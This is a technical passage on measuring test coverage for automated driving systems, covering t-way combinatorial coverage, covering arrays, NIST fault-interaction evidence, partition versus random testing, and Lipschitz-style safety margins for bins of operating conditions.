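Schäfer and Cichon suggest that using cubes could avoid having to list every possible obstacle. That works only if a cube is at least as hard to detect as the real objects it stands for. Size isn't the only property that affects a laser scanner, and a thin cable or a dark, poorly reflecting object might return too few points for the software to recognise. The micro-ODD also leaves all other weather and times of day untested. Dividing an ODD into micro-ODDs doesn't reduce the total number of cells in the ODD. Repeating the 56 runs on the same route for five kinds of weather and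 six four-hour periods would take 5 × 6 × 56 = 1,680 runs.

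## Covering two or three attributes at a time

A developer can keep every attribute and cell but set a lower target, testing every combination of bins for each set of two or three attributes rather than for all attributes at once. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of bin combinations, counted across every set of t attributes, that appear in at least one test. Per-attribute coverage is the case t = 1, and joint coverage is the case where t equals the number of attributes.

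With d attributes of k bins each, there are C(d,t) ways to choose t attributes, where C(d,t) = d! / (t! × (d − t)!). Each choice has k^t combinations of bins, so

number of t-way combinations = C(d,t) × k^t

A test at steady conditions contains one combination from each choice of t attributes, which is 1/k^t of the total. For N random tests with all bins equally likely, the earlier formula for expected coverage therefore applies with k^t in place of k:

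expected t-way coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/k^t)^N

The table applies this to 100 random tests of an ODD that has ten attributes with five bins each.

| t | Ways to choose t attributes | Combinations | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 1,125 | 98.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 15,000 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 210 | 131,250 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 252 | 787,500 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

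A developer could describe these 100 tests as covering 98% of the ODD, counting pairs of attribute values, or a thousandth of one percent of it, counting full combinations. The number of attributes doesn't appear in the pairwise coverage formula, so 100 random tests would also cover 98.3% of the pairs in an ODD with 50 attributes. A developer can therefore achieve high pairwise coverage for an ODD of almost any size.

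Pairwise coverage depends heavily on how the developer varies the conditions, though. A common method is to start from a default test and change one attribute at a time. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues derive the coverage this gives in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. With ten attributes of five bins each, the method takes 41 tests and covers 36% of pairs. Each pair of attributes has 25 combinations, and the tests cover nine of them, the default and the eight in which one attribute has changed. They miss the 16 in which both have changed. By the formula above, 41 random tests would cover about 81% of pairs. Tests with higher pairwise coverage don't always find more faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 faults planted in five programs, where changing one value at a time found as many faults as pairwise suites did, with fewer tests.

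### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that contains every t-way combination at least once, so its t-way coverage is 100%. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give a small one for three on-off switches. With three yes-or-no driving conditions in place of the switches, it looks like this:

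| Test | Heavy rain | Low sun | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so these four tests cover every pair of values. The full grid has eight cells. None of the four tests combines heavy rain, low sun and high speed, the conditions of the lane-marking fault in the earlier example.

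The same pattern works for more attributes. Test 1 sets every attribute to "no", and each attribute is "yes" in a different two of the three remaining tests. With six tests, the developer can again set everything to "no" in the first and make each attribute "yes" in a different three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests cover every pair among ten attributes.

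Any two of the ten attributes take all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Both are "no" in test 1. In the other five tests, they are "yes" equally often but not in the same tests, so each is "yes" at least once while the other is "no". Each is also "yes" in more than half of those five tests, so both are "yes" together at least once. By the same construction, ten tests cover every pair of 126 attributes, and twenty tests cover every pair of 92,378. The number of attributes roughly doubles with each extra test, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

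A similar result holds for more bins and higher t. On average, N random tests leave

C(d,t) × k^t × (1 − 1/k^t)^N

combinations uncovered. Once this average is below 1, at least one set of N tests must leave none uncovered. Each additional test reduces the average by a fixed percentage, whereas doubling the number of attributes multiplies it by only about 2^t, and a fixed number of extra tests makes up for that. For pairs of attributes with five bins, the average drops below 1 at 173 tests for 10 attributes, 208 for 20 and 242 for 40. Carefully designed arrays need fewer tests.

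Kuhn and colleagues give the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t attributes as growing in proportion to k^t × log d, where d is the number of attributes and k is the number of values each can take. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 joint combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three of them. With four values per attribute, 151 designed tests cover all the three-way combinations, while random testing needs more than 900.

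The number of tests grows with k^t, so developers can't simply choose a high t. Raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of bins, and halving the width of every bin multiplies it by about 2^t. For twenty attributes of ten bins each, *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) reports that a tool could cover all pairs in 180 tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) estimates that covering all 4-way combinations of the same attributes would take 20,000 tests.

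If the attributes have different numbers of bins, the two with the most bins determine the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs. In the earlier 144-cell example, these are speed and sun elevation, so covering all pairs takes 12 × 4 = 48 tests, a third of the grid. Two of those tests combine the lowest sun with speeds above 100 km/h, and the lane-marking fault appears only if at least one of them also has heavy rain. If the developer assigns the rain classes at random while still covering all pairs, the probability that the suite misses the fault is (2/3)², or 44%.

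### The argument for stopping at a small t

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues reasoned that if every failure depends on the values of at most t variables, testing all t-way combinations is as good as exhaustive testing. They also required that each variable have only a few discrete values and that failures not depend on complex sequences of events. For continuous variables, they proposed dividing the values into classes within which the system behaves the same, and called the result "pseudoexhaustive".

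For an automated car or aircraft, the argument has three premises:

1. Failures of past software involved only a few interacting variables.
2. Failures of the system under test will also involve only a few.
3. The bins separate failing values from passing ones, so that any test in a bin gives the same result.

The evidence for low-order failures in past software comes mainly from NIST. Its researchers read bug reports and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. The table shows the percentage of failures that involved at most t conditions, as compiled in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

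| Software | Sample | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 194 bugs | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 171 bugs | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 329 error reports | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | not stated | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
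| TCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | planted faults | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

No failure in the table involved more than six conditions. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, 93% involved a single condition and none involved more than three. But the share of failures that pairs would reveal ranges from 53% to 97%. That is a weak basis for stopping at t = 2, the level EASA's objective on pairs of parameters calls for. Kuhn and colleagues say that pairwise testing isn't sufficient for mission-critical software.

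The samples also have gaps. The medical figures come from 109 of 342 recalls because the other reports lacked enough detail. Kuhn and Reilly warn that the bug databases don't show how thoroughly the software had been tested, so the reports may contain mainly the bugs that were easy to find. This is a serious problem for the argument because a failure that needs eight simultaneous conditions could remain undiscovered for years. They also note a bias in the other direction, because web server reports often listed many settings, some of which may have been irrelevant to the failure.

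Complex bugs seem to involve more variables. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* compares simple, reproducible bugs with "Mandelbugs", which depend on indirect factors and are hard to reproduce, and finds that Mandelbugs have a higher interaction strength. If testing removes the simple bugs first, the bugs that remain in a finished product should be harder to trigger. The 2004 data didn't clearly show this, because the recalled medical devices had simpler failures than the software still in development.

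In *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?*, NIST now calls 4-way to 6-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason!" and cautions that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

### Coverage of real test suites

Any existing test suite covers some share of the t-way combinations, so measuring t-way coverage doesn't require a covering array. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016, updated March 2026) lists results for suites that engineers designed by other methods.

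| Suite | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% | |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| Aircraft system test | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 69.7% | |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Apache Lang (software library) | 68.6% | 44.0% | | | |
| Adobe data analytics (six suites) | 12–65% | 1–39% | | | |

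The spacecraft control suite in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) had nearly 7,500 tests and 82 variables, 75 of which had only two values. A random test has a 1/32 chance of covering a given 5-way combination of two-valued variables, so 7,500 random tests would cover practically all of them. The suite missed nearly half of all 5-way combinations. Engineers had designed it around normal operation and particular fault scenarios, so many settings probably changed together or hardly at all. Some of the missing combinations may also be impossible.

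The rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because a high score was much easier to achieve for the aircraft system than for the spacecraft. The aircraft system had only seven variables with two to four values each, or 768 joint combinations.

"2-way coverage" can also mean either the share of value pairs that the tests contain or the share of variable pairs for which they contain every combination of values. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012) give an example with four tests of four yes-or-no variables. The tests contain 19 of the 24 value pairs (79%), but they contain all four combinations for only two of the six variable pairs (33%). The second measure, which the paper calls simple coverage, is stricter. For the spacecraft control suite, the figures are 94% of value pairs and 82% of variable pairs. A developer who reports pairwise coverage should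 therefore state which measure it is.

### Failures of learned systems

NIST's researchers suggested that few variables interact in ordinary software because programs choose what to do at branching statements, such as "if pressure is below 10", and most of these test few variables. Of 7,685 branching expressions in avionics software, 74% contained one variable and 98% contained at most three. Failures involved somewhat more variables than the branches did, but followed a similar curve.

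This explanation doesn't carry over to a neural network, which computes its output from all its inputs together through layers of weighted sums. The network may still fail mostly in simple combinations, but the developer has to show this from the network's behaviour. In the NIST data, a combination of values also typically either causes a failure or doesn't, whereas an image classifier has an error rate for each combination of conditions. If a network misses 5% of pedestrians in rain at dusk, a single test of that combination will pass 95% of the time, and the combination will still count as covered.

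Researchers have studied combinations of attributes mainly by distorting images and text. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured the accuracy of classifiers under distortions such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at several levels of severity. They tested one or two distortions at a time, trained a second model on the results, and used it to predict accuracy under combinations of three and four. Across five image and language tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer classifier runs.

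This suggests that higher-order interactions matter little for average accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence about isolated failures. In one of their examples, three distortions with five non-zero levels each have 125 three-way combinations. If accuracy dropped from 90% to zero in one of these combinations, the average over all 125 would fall by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the prediction error.

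Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked for isolated failures by testing a full grid. They gave four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, 1,500 questions with the image, the wording or both distorted. Five kinds of image distortion and five kinds of text distortion, each at four strengths, gave 20 × 20 = 400 joint conditions per question. The two Qwen models passed some questions both without distortion and in all 40 tests with a single distortion. Of these questions, 26–29% failed under at least one joint condition, though fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on them failed. About 90% of the failures recurred when rerun, so random variation can't explain most of them.

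They also tried covering arrays of 25 tests each, which included every pair of values for any two of four attributes: the kind of image distortion, its strength, the kind of text distortion and its strength. Despite 100% pairwise coverage, these arrays found only 53–57% of the questions that had a joint failure. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest distortions found 65–68%, and an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%.

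The same experiment shows that the number of attributes involved in a failure depends on how the developer defines them. If the distorted image is one attribute with 20 values and the distorted text is another, there are 400 pairs, and 25 tests cover only 6.25% of them. A failure that requires blur at strength 1 and a certain text error at strength 2 then involves two attributes, but it involves four if type and strength are separate attributes. A claim that failures involve "at most three attributes" is therefore meaningful only for a specified list of attributes.

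Evidence on interaction order is more limited for driving systems. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether simulated driving tests are adequate, includes pairs because failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. It combines single-attribute and pairwise coverage into one weighted score, which can hide the gap between the two. The twelve tests in the earlier example covered 100% of individual bins and 37.5% of pairs, so with equal weights they would score 69%. Nobody seems to have published a count for automated driving comparable to NIST's, so choosing t = 2 or t = 3 for a learned driving system still means assuming that findings from other software apply.

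### Bins that mix failing and passing values

Even if all failures involve just two attributes, pairwise testing finds them reliably only if the bins are right. Suppose a car fails in heavy rain above 115 km/h. A test in heavy rain at 112 km/h covers the pair of heavy rain and 110–120 km/h, but passes.

A wrong range has the same effect. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4. The failure involved only one variable, but if testers had taken the velocity range from Ariane 4, even tests with 100% coverage at the highest possible t would have missed it.

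There may also be no single set of bins that suits every situation. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) point out in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that speeds that are equivalent on a straight road may not be equivalent in a sharp turn. The right bin edges for speed then depend on the shape of the road, but an ordinary grid uses the same speed bins everywhere.

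One study used a simulated adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, to test how the values chosen for continuous attributes affect fault detection. The researchers made 50 faulty versions of the system and counted how many each test suite detected. For one suite, experts divided each continuous attribute into three ranges and picked a fixed value for each range, and 80 scenarios covered all pairs. Another suite, with 30 scenarios, covered only the pairs of categories, such as vehicle types, and drew speeds and other continuous values at random from their whole range. It detected about as many faulty versions as the suite of 80. Covering all pairs of the experts' ranges therefore added little when every test in a range used the same value.

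In a covering array, each bin of an attribute appears in many tests, so a developer can choose a different value within the bin each time without adding tests or changing the coverage percentage. For example, thirty tests in the 110–120 km/h bin could use thirty different speeds.

### Comparing operation with training data

The measures so far compare tests with all the combinations that the ODD allows. For a learned system, it may be more useful to compare the conditions it meets with those in its training data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this, now known as set-difference coverage. If A is the set of t-way combinations met in operation and B is the set in the training data, then

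set-difference coverage = (number of combinations in A but not in B) / (number of combinations in A)

The name is confusing because a high value is bad. A value of 0 means that the training data contained every combination met in operation, and 1 means that it contained none.

For example, Kuhn and colleagues describe a vehicle simulation that includes snow with cloudy skies and dry weather with sunny skies, but not snow with sunny skies. If the training data came from this simulation and the vehicle then met all three combinations on the road, set-difference coverage for pairs would be 1/3. Per-attribute coverage would show no gap, because the training data includes snow, dry weather, clouds and sun.

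The measure doesn't require a list of possible combinations, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to exclude snow at 30 °C. It does require data from operation, and a short trial in good weather may give a value of zero just because the vehicle encountered so few conditions. A combination also counts as present in the training data whether it occurs there once or a million times.

Developers can also help locate faults by listing the combinations that appear in failing tests and removing those that also appear in passing tests. In a deterministic program with discrete inputs, any combination left might have caused the failure, and any combination removed can't be sufficient to cause it. With binned continuous attributes, this method can wrongly rule out a combination, because a pass at 112 km/h would rule out the whole 110–120 km/h bin.

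### Does coverage predict a network's errors?

In 2019, Li and colleagues criticised coverage measures based on activity inside a neural network, such as which combinations of neurons a test activates. They argued that most of the possible combinations never arise from natural inputs and mainly correspond to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network. In initial experiments, they also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network misclassified.

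In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit; whether its shape contains a closed loop; its average darkness, sorted into four bins; and its position in a 25-square map. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers, so that similar images usually land near each other. They compared the pairs of attribute values found in the upright images with those found in the rotated images.

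| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy, no new pairs | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

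The last two columns are the best evidence that coverage is useful. At every angle, the network did much worse on images that contained a pair of values absent from the upright images. When the researchers instead flagged every image in any map square that contained such an image, the difference was much smaller, and it reversed at 75 and 90 degrees. The pairs therefore provided information beyond what the map squares provided.

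Cody and colleagues concluded that their results refute the claim that coverage and error are uncorrelated. The correlation they report is between accuracy and the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, which rises steadily with the angle. A developer would normally want the opposite comparison, the share of pairs in operation that are missing from training. That share rose only from 7% at 15 degrees to 9% at 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. A monitor based on it would have given almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

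Most errors also occurred on images without any new pair. At 90 degrees, the network misclassified 79% of these images, and they accounted for about two thirds of its errors.

The result also depended on the choice of attributes. The correlation disappeared without the autoencoder map, because darkness and closed loops hardly change when an image rotates. The researchers added the map because they needed an attribute that responded to rotation, but people can choose an attribute this way only if they already know what will change. Two of the other attributes, the digit and the closed loop, come from the correct label, which is unknown when a system is in use.

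The experiment compares attributes of the images in two datasets, so it also does not test the measures that Li and colleagues had criticised, which count neuron activity against all possible combinations. The experiment's result and their criticism could both be right, because coverage of well-chosen input attributes may predict errors even if neuron coverage does not.

Coverage has also proved more informative for some datasets than for others. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to reduce this dependence on the dataset by transforming the data before binning it. Metric learning finds a transformation that moves examples of different classes further apart. They applied three such methods to six public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and divided each continuous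 feature into five bins. They then trained three types of classifier and measured how much set-difference coverage differed between correctly and incorrectly classified test data, for t = 2, 3 and 4.

That made 18 combinations of dataset and t. The best of the three transformations gave a larger difference than the original data in 10 cases, about the same in 5 and a smaller one in 3, all for rice. This comparison favours metric learning because it takes the best of three methods each time. The transformations also used the class labels of all the data, including the test data, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

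Another problem is that good classifiers make few errors, so the misclassified group is usually much smaller than the correctly classified group. It will therefore contain fewer of the training combinations even if errors occur at random. In the cancer dataset, a test set had about 114 cases, so a classifier with 92% accuracy would get only about nine wrong. The only case with almost no difference in coverage was a decision tree on the yeast dataset, which had 48% accuracy and therefore two groups of nearly equal size. Drawing random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the difference is due to size alone.

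## What one test shows about the rest of its cell

The usual hit rule counts a cell as covered after a single test. Treating a covered cell as evidence of safety makes sense only if the system behaves the same way throughout the cell, so that a pass at one point implies a pass at every other. The coverage figure doesn't show whether it does.

Suppose a developer bins sun elevation in steps of 10 degrees, and glare blinds the car's camera whenever the sun is between 4 and 6 degrees above the horizon. The failures occupy 2 of the lowest bin's 10 degrees, so one test at a random elevation in that bin has a 20% chance of finding them. Four times out of five, the test passes and the bin counts as covered despite the fault. With n random tests, the probability of finding the fault is 1 − 0.8^n, so it takes 14 tests to exceed 95%.

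If the fault also depends on other attributes, failures fill much less of the cell. When they fill a fifth of the bin in each of three attributes, they fill 0.2³ = 0.8% of the cell, and finding at least one with 95% confidence takes 373 tests.

| Attributes involved | Share of the cell that fails | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
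| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 5 | 0.032% | about 9,400 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | about 29 million |

One passing test rules out very little. If the system failed in 94% of a cell, a randomly chosen test would still pass 6% of the time, so a single pass can't rule out even a 94% failure rate at 95% confidence.

If the failures form a single block, it takes fewer evenly spaced tests than random ones to find them. Tests at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 degrees will always find the glare fault, and 5³ = 125 evenly spaced tests are enough for a block that spans a fifth of the bin in each of three attributes. But if the same 2 degrees of failures were split into ten separate strips, each 0.2 degrees wide, all five tests could miss them. A random test would still have a 20% chance of hitting a failure, however the failures were arranged.

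### Partition testing

Software testers worked on this problem decades before anyone measured ODD coverage. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tests some from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group homogeneous if the program succeeds on every input in it or fails on every one. One test is enough for a homogeneous group, but the glare bin is mixed, so one test there may mislead.

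Homogeneous groups always exist in principle, because a boundary could run exactly around the inputs that fail. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models testing as a search through such groups, where the tester doesn't know in advance which ones fail, but in practice the tester doesn't know the boundaries either.

Hamlet and Taylor explain the difficulty with a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A tester could group the inputs by both the correct answer and the program's answer. One group would contain equilateral triangles that the program labels equilateral, another isosceles triangles that it labels equilateral, and so on. Every group is homogeneous, and the program is correct if all the groups with mismatched labels are empty. But passing tests can't show that those groups are empty, because a passing test always comes from a group where the labels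 match. The tester needs a proof, which would make the tests unnecessary. In the same way, a developer who knew to put bin edges at 4 and 6 degrees would already know about the glare.

Testing every possible input avoids the problem. *Proofs from Tests*, a blog post about using test suites to support formal proofs, gives the example of a function that decodes a binary ARM instruction. A continuous attribute has too many values to test them all, unless the software rounds them first.

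### One test in each of two cells

Mixed cells could still be useful if they spread the tests out. To find out how useful, researchers compared partition testing with random testing, which ignores the cells and picks points from the whole domain. Let θ be the share of the domain that fails. The probability that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n

Now let θᵢ be the share of cell i that fails and nᵢ the number of tests in that cell. The probability for partition testing is

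1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^(nᵢ)

where Π means the product over all the cells. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, set out the assumptions behind both formulas. The cells don't overlap, testers choose points independently and uniformly, and both methods use the same total number of tests.

Suppose one cell holds 1% of the domain and another holds 99%, and the system fails in 1% of the domain. The developer can run only two tests.

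| Where the failures lie | Two random tests | One test in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| They fill the small cell | 1.99% | 100% |
| They are all in the large cell | 1.99% | 1.01% |

If the small cell contains only failures, partition testing is certain to find one, while random testing almost always misses them. If the failures are all in the large cell, the test in the small cell is wasted, which nearly halves the chance of finding one. Extra tests in a small cell help when failures are denser there than elsewhere and hurt when they are sparser.

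Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend cells based narrowly on expected failures. A developer with good reason to worry about low sun in heavy rain should give that combination its own cell and test it more than its size would justify. This advice doesn't support an ordinary ODD grid, whose cell boundaries are mostly set by round numbers or weather classes.

### When partitioning never does worse

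In 1991 Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this to cells of different sizes, if each cell's number of tests is proportional to its size. Chen and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, this proportional allocation is the only one that does at least as well as random testing no matter where the failures are.

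The proof is short. If each cell's share of the tests, nᵢ/n, equals its share of the domain, then the weighted average of the passing shares 1 − θᵢ is 1 − θ. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary weighted average, so

Π (1 − θᵢ)^(nᵢ/n) ≤ 1 − θ

Raising both sides to the power n makes the left side the probability that partition testing misses every failure and the right side the corresponding probability for random testing.

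Unequal bins can break the condition. In the example with twelve tests, heavy rain, from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, takes up 85% of the range but gets only four of the tests. Suppose the car fails whenever rain exceeds 40 mm/h, which is 20% of the range and 24% of the heavy class. If the developer picks the intensity at random within each class, the twelve tests have a 66% chance of finding the fault. If the developer picks all twelve intensities at random from the whole range, the chance is 93%. Testing by class in this way is therefore not the safest way to find faults whose location is unknown, though the developer may have good reason to test light rain often because it is more common.

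When the condition holds, the benefit depends on how well the cells match the regions where failures occur. Suppose a grid has 144 cells of equal size with one random test in each, and the failure regions have the same total volume as one cell.

| Position of the failures | Chance that at least one of the 144 tests fails |
|---|---|
| They fill one cell exactly | 100% |
| Half of each of two cells | 75% |
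| An eighth of each of eight cells | 66% |
| An equal share of every cell | 63% |

With 144 random tests over the whole domain, the chance that at least one lands in the failure region is 63% in every case. A cell-shaped failure region offset by half a bin in all three attributes overlaps eight cells, so placing one test in each cell raises that chance by only about 2 percentage points.

The average number of failing tests is one in every row and also for random testing, so equal cells don't increase it. They only reduce the chance of finding no failures, by keeping several tests from falling in the same place.

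If all 144 tests pass, joint coverage is 100%, and the developer can be 95% confident that failures fill less than 2.1% of the domain. Passing 144 tests drawn at random from the whole domain would support the same claim, although they would cover only about 63% of the cells. The 2.1% limit applies only to the domain as a whole. If half of a particular cell fails, its single test still has a 50% chance of passing.

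Experiments showed a similarly small benefit from partitioning. When Duran and Ntafos simulated both methods in 1984, partition testing found faults only slightly more often than random testing, which Glenford Myers had called "probably the poorest" way to design tests in 1979. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing would probably cost less per fault if dividing up the inputs was expensive. Hamlet and Taylor thought it "certainly counterintuitive" that the best systematic method barely beat the worst, so they varied the parameters, but got similar results.

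Weyuker and Jeng showed that dividing a cell into as many equal parts as there are planned tests, and putting one test in each, never lowers the chance of finding a failure. In the glare example, 14 random tests give 100% coverage of the 10-degree bin and find the fault with probability 96%. Dividing the bin into 14 equal strips of about 0.7 degrees and testing a random elevation in each gives the same coverage but is certain to find the fault, because at least one strip lies entirely between 4 and 6 degrees.

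A test can also lose its value after it exposes a fault. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once developers fix the faults that a set of tests exposed, there's no reason to think those tests have any further significance. Suppose a test at 5 degrees fails, the developer retrains the camera's network on images from that test, and the car then passes. The network may have learned to handle those images without improving at 4.5 degrees, but the bin now has a pass and counts as covered.

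### Neural networks between test points

A neural network has no branching statements whose thresholds could serve as bin edges. Stefani and colleagues note that nearby inputs can be far apart in a network's internal representation, so a narrow cell may still contain very different behaviour. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar tests also hold for the conditions between them.

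Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, formalised and evaluated the step that turns a continuous range of parameters into separate test scenarios for driving functions that use deep neural networks. According to Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, this experiment shows that particular ways of choosing the scenarios can't provide a sufficient argument for safety.

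Weissensteiner and Stettinger add that the experiment tested only perception, which limits what it implies for a whole car. A car combines many camera frames and often other sensors, so it may brake in time even if the network misses an object in one frame. But a small change in what the camera detects could also make the car choose a different manoeuvre. Weissensteiner and Stettinger still use bins. They accept that binning introduces errors about where a vehicle passes or fails, and they include the resulting variance in their acceptance criteria.

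A developer can check a bin width by testing between the existing points. If the new results keep matching those at neighbouring points, wide failure regions become unlikely, but narrow ones can go undetected through many rounds of testing. Suppose 100 slivers of failure, each 0.001 degrees wide, lie at random places in the 10-degree bin and together fill 1% of it. Twenty tests at half-degree intervals would have an 82% chance of missing them all, and forty tests would have a 67% chance.

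Such narrow failures may not matter for sun elevation. The sun rises by at most a quarter of a degree a minute, so it would cross a sliver in about a quarter of a second, and the car might use earlier frames to stay in its lane. They matter more for an attribute that stays constant during a drive, such as the camera's mounting angle. A car whose camera was mounted at an angle within a sliver could have the fault all the time.

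### Running a fault without seeing it

A test can also pass at a point where the system contains an active fault. In Jeffrey Voas's PIE model, a fault shows only if the faulty code executes, it infects the program's state with a wrong value, and that value propagates to an observable output.

Suppose a car's planner calculates braking distance in rain with a friction coefficient of 0.7, when the correct value is 0.5. The car then keeps a gap of that distance or 60 metres, whichever is longer.

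| Speed in rain | Correct braking distance | Planner's value | Gap kept | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 20 m | 60 m | none |
| 85 km/h | 57 m | 41 m | 60 m | none |
| 89 km/h | 62 m | 45 m | 60 m | 2 m too short |
| 115 km/h | 104 m | 74 m | 74 m | 30 m too short |

Every test in rain executes the fault, and the planner's value is wrong whenever the car is moving. But the gap is too short only above about 87 km/h, so a test at a random speed in the bin from 80 to 90 km/h has only a 27% chance of producing a gap that is too short. Even then, the tester will notice only by measuring the gap or by making the car ahead brake hard enough for the shorter gap to matter.

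Stefani and colleagues write that covering a bin satisfies only the execution condition, which requires a test to run the faulty code. But a test can fall in the right cell without meeting even that condition. If the fault were in the part of the planner that handles merging traffic, a test in heavy rain at 115 km/h on an empty road would cover the cell without running the faulty code.

Voas's model fits neural networks less naturally. Every input passes through every layer, so execution is almost guaranteed, and the fault is usually spread over many weights. Propagation still matters, because a network may give a pedestrian a much lower confidence score than it should, and the test will still pass if the score stays above the threshold for braking. Recording the score as well as the outcome would show how close the car came to failing.

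Stefani and colleagues suggest strengthening the evidence from each region by combining coverage with fault injection or mutation-based analysis, in which developers plant faults and check whether the tests find them. If the tests in a cell detected only 27 of 100 planted faults, a clean result there would mean little. A high detection rate would be more reassuring, but only if the real faults resemble the planted ones.

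### From one point to a whole cell

A developer can justify a claim about a whole cell with a limit on how quickly the system's safety can change as conditions vary. This requires measuring a safety margin, not just recording a pass or fail. In a braking test, the margin could be the distance left to an obstacle when the car stops. If the car hits the obstacle, the margin is negative, and its size is the extra distance the car needed to stop.

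Let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of the attribute, and let h be half the width of the bin. No point in the bin is further than h from the centre, so

margin anywhere in the bin ≥ margin at the centre − L × h

If the margin at the centre is greater than L × h, the whole bin is safe, including the points nobody tested. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a change of 1 degree in sun elevation can change the margin by at most 3 metres. For a bin from 0 to 10 degrees, L × h is 15 metres, so one test at 5 degrees covers the bin if the car stops more than 15 metres short of the obstacle. If it stops 9 metres short, the test covers only elevations between 2 and 8 degrees, and the developer needs more tests near the ends of the bin. A test with a margin of 1 metre covers only a third of a degree on either side. The closer the car is to failing, the more tests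 the developer needs, and if the margin reaches zero anywhere in the bin, no number of tests can show that the whole bin is safe.

With several attributes, the worst-case changes add up, so the margin at the centre must exceed the sum of L × h over all the attributes. One example is the cell in the 144-cell grid with heavy rain, the lowest sun and speeds of 110 to 120 km/h. The rate for speed comes from braking at 5 m/s², and the rates for rain and sun are assumptions.

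| Attribute | Half-width of the bin | Largest change in margin per unit | L × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 21.2 mm/h | 2 m | 42.4 m |
| Sun elevation | 7.5 degrees | 3 m | 22.5 m |
| Speed | 5 km/h | 1.85 m | 9.3 m |
| Total | | | 74.2 m |

The car would have to stop more than 74 metres short of the obstacle for one test to cover this cell. Dividing every bin into five would reduce that distance to about 15 metres but would increase the grid from 144 cells to 18,000.

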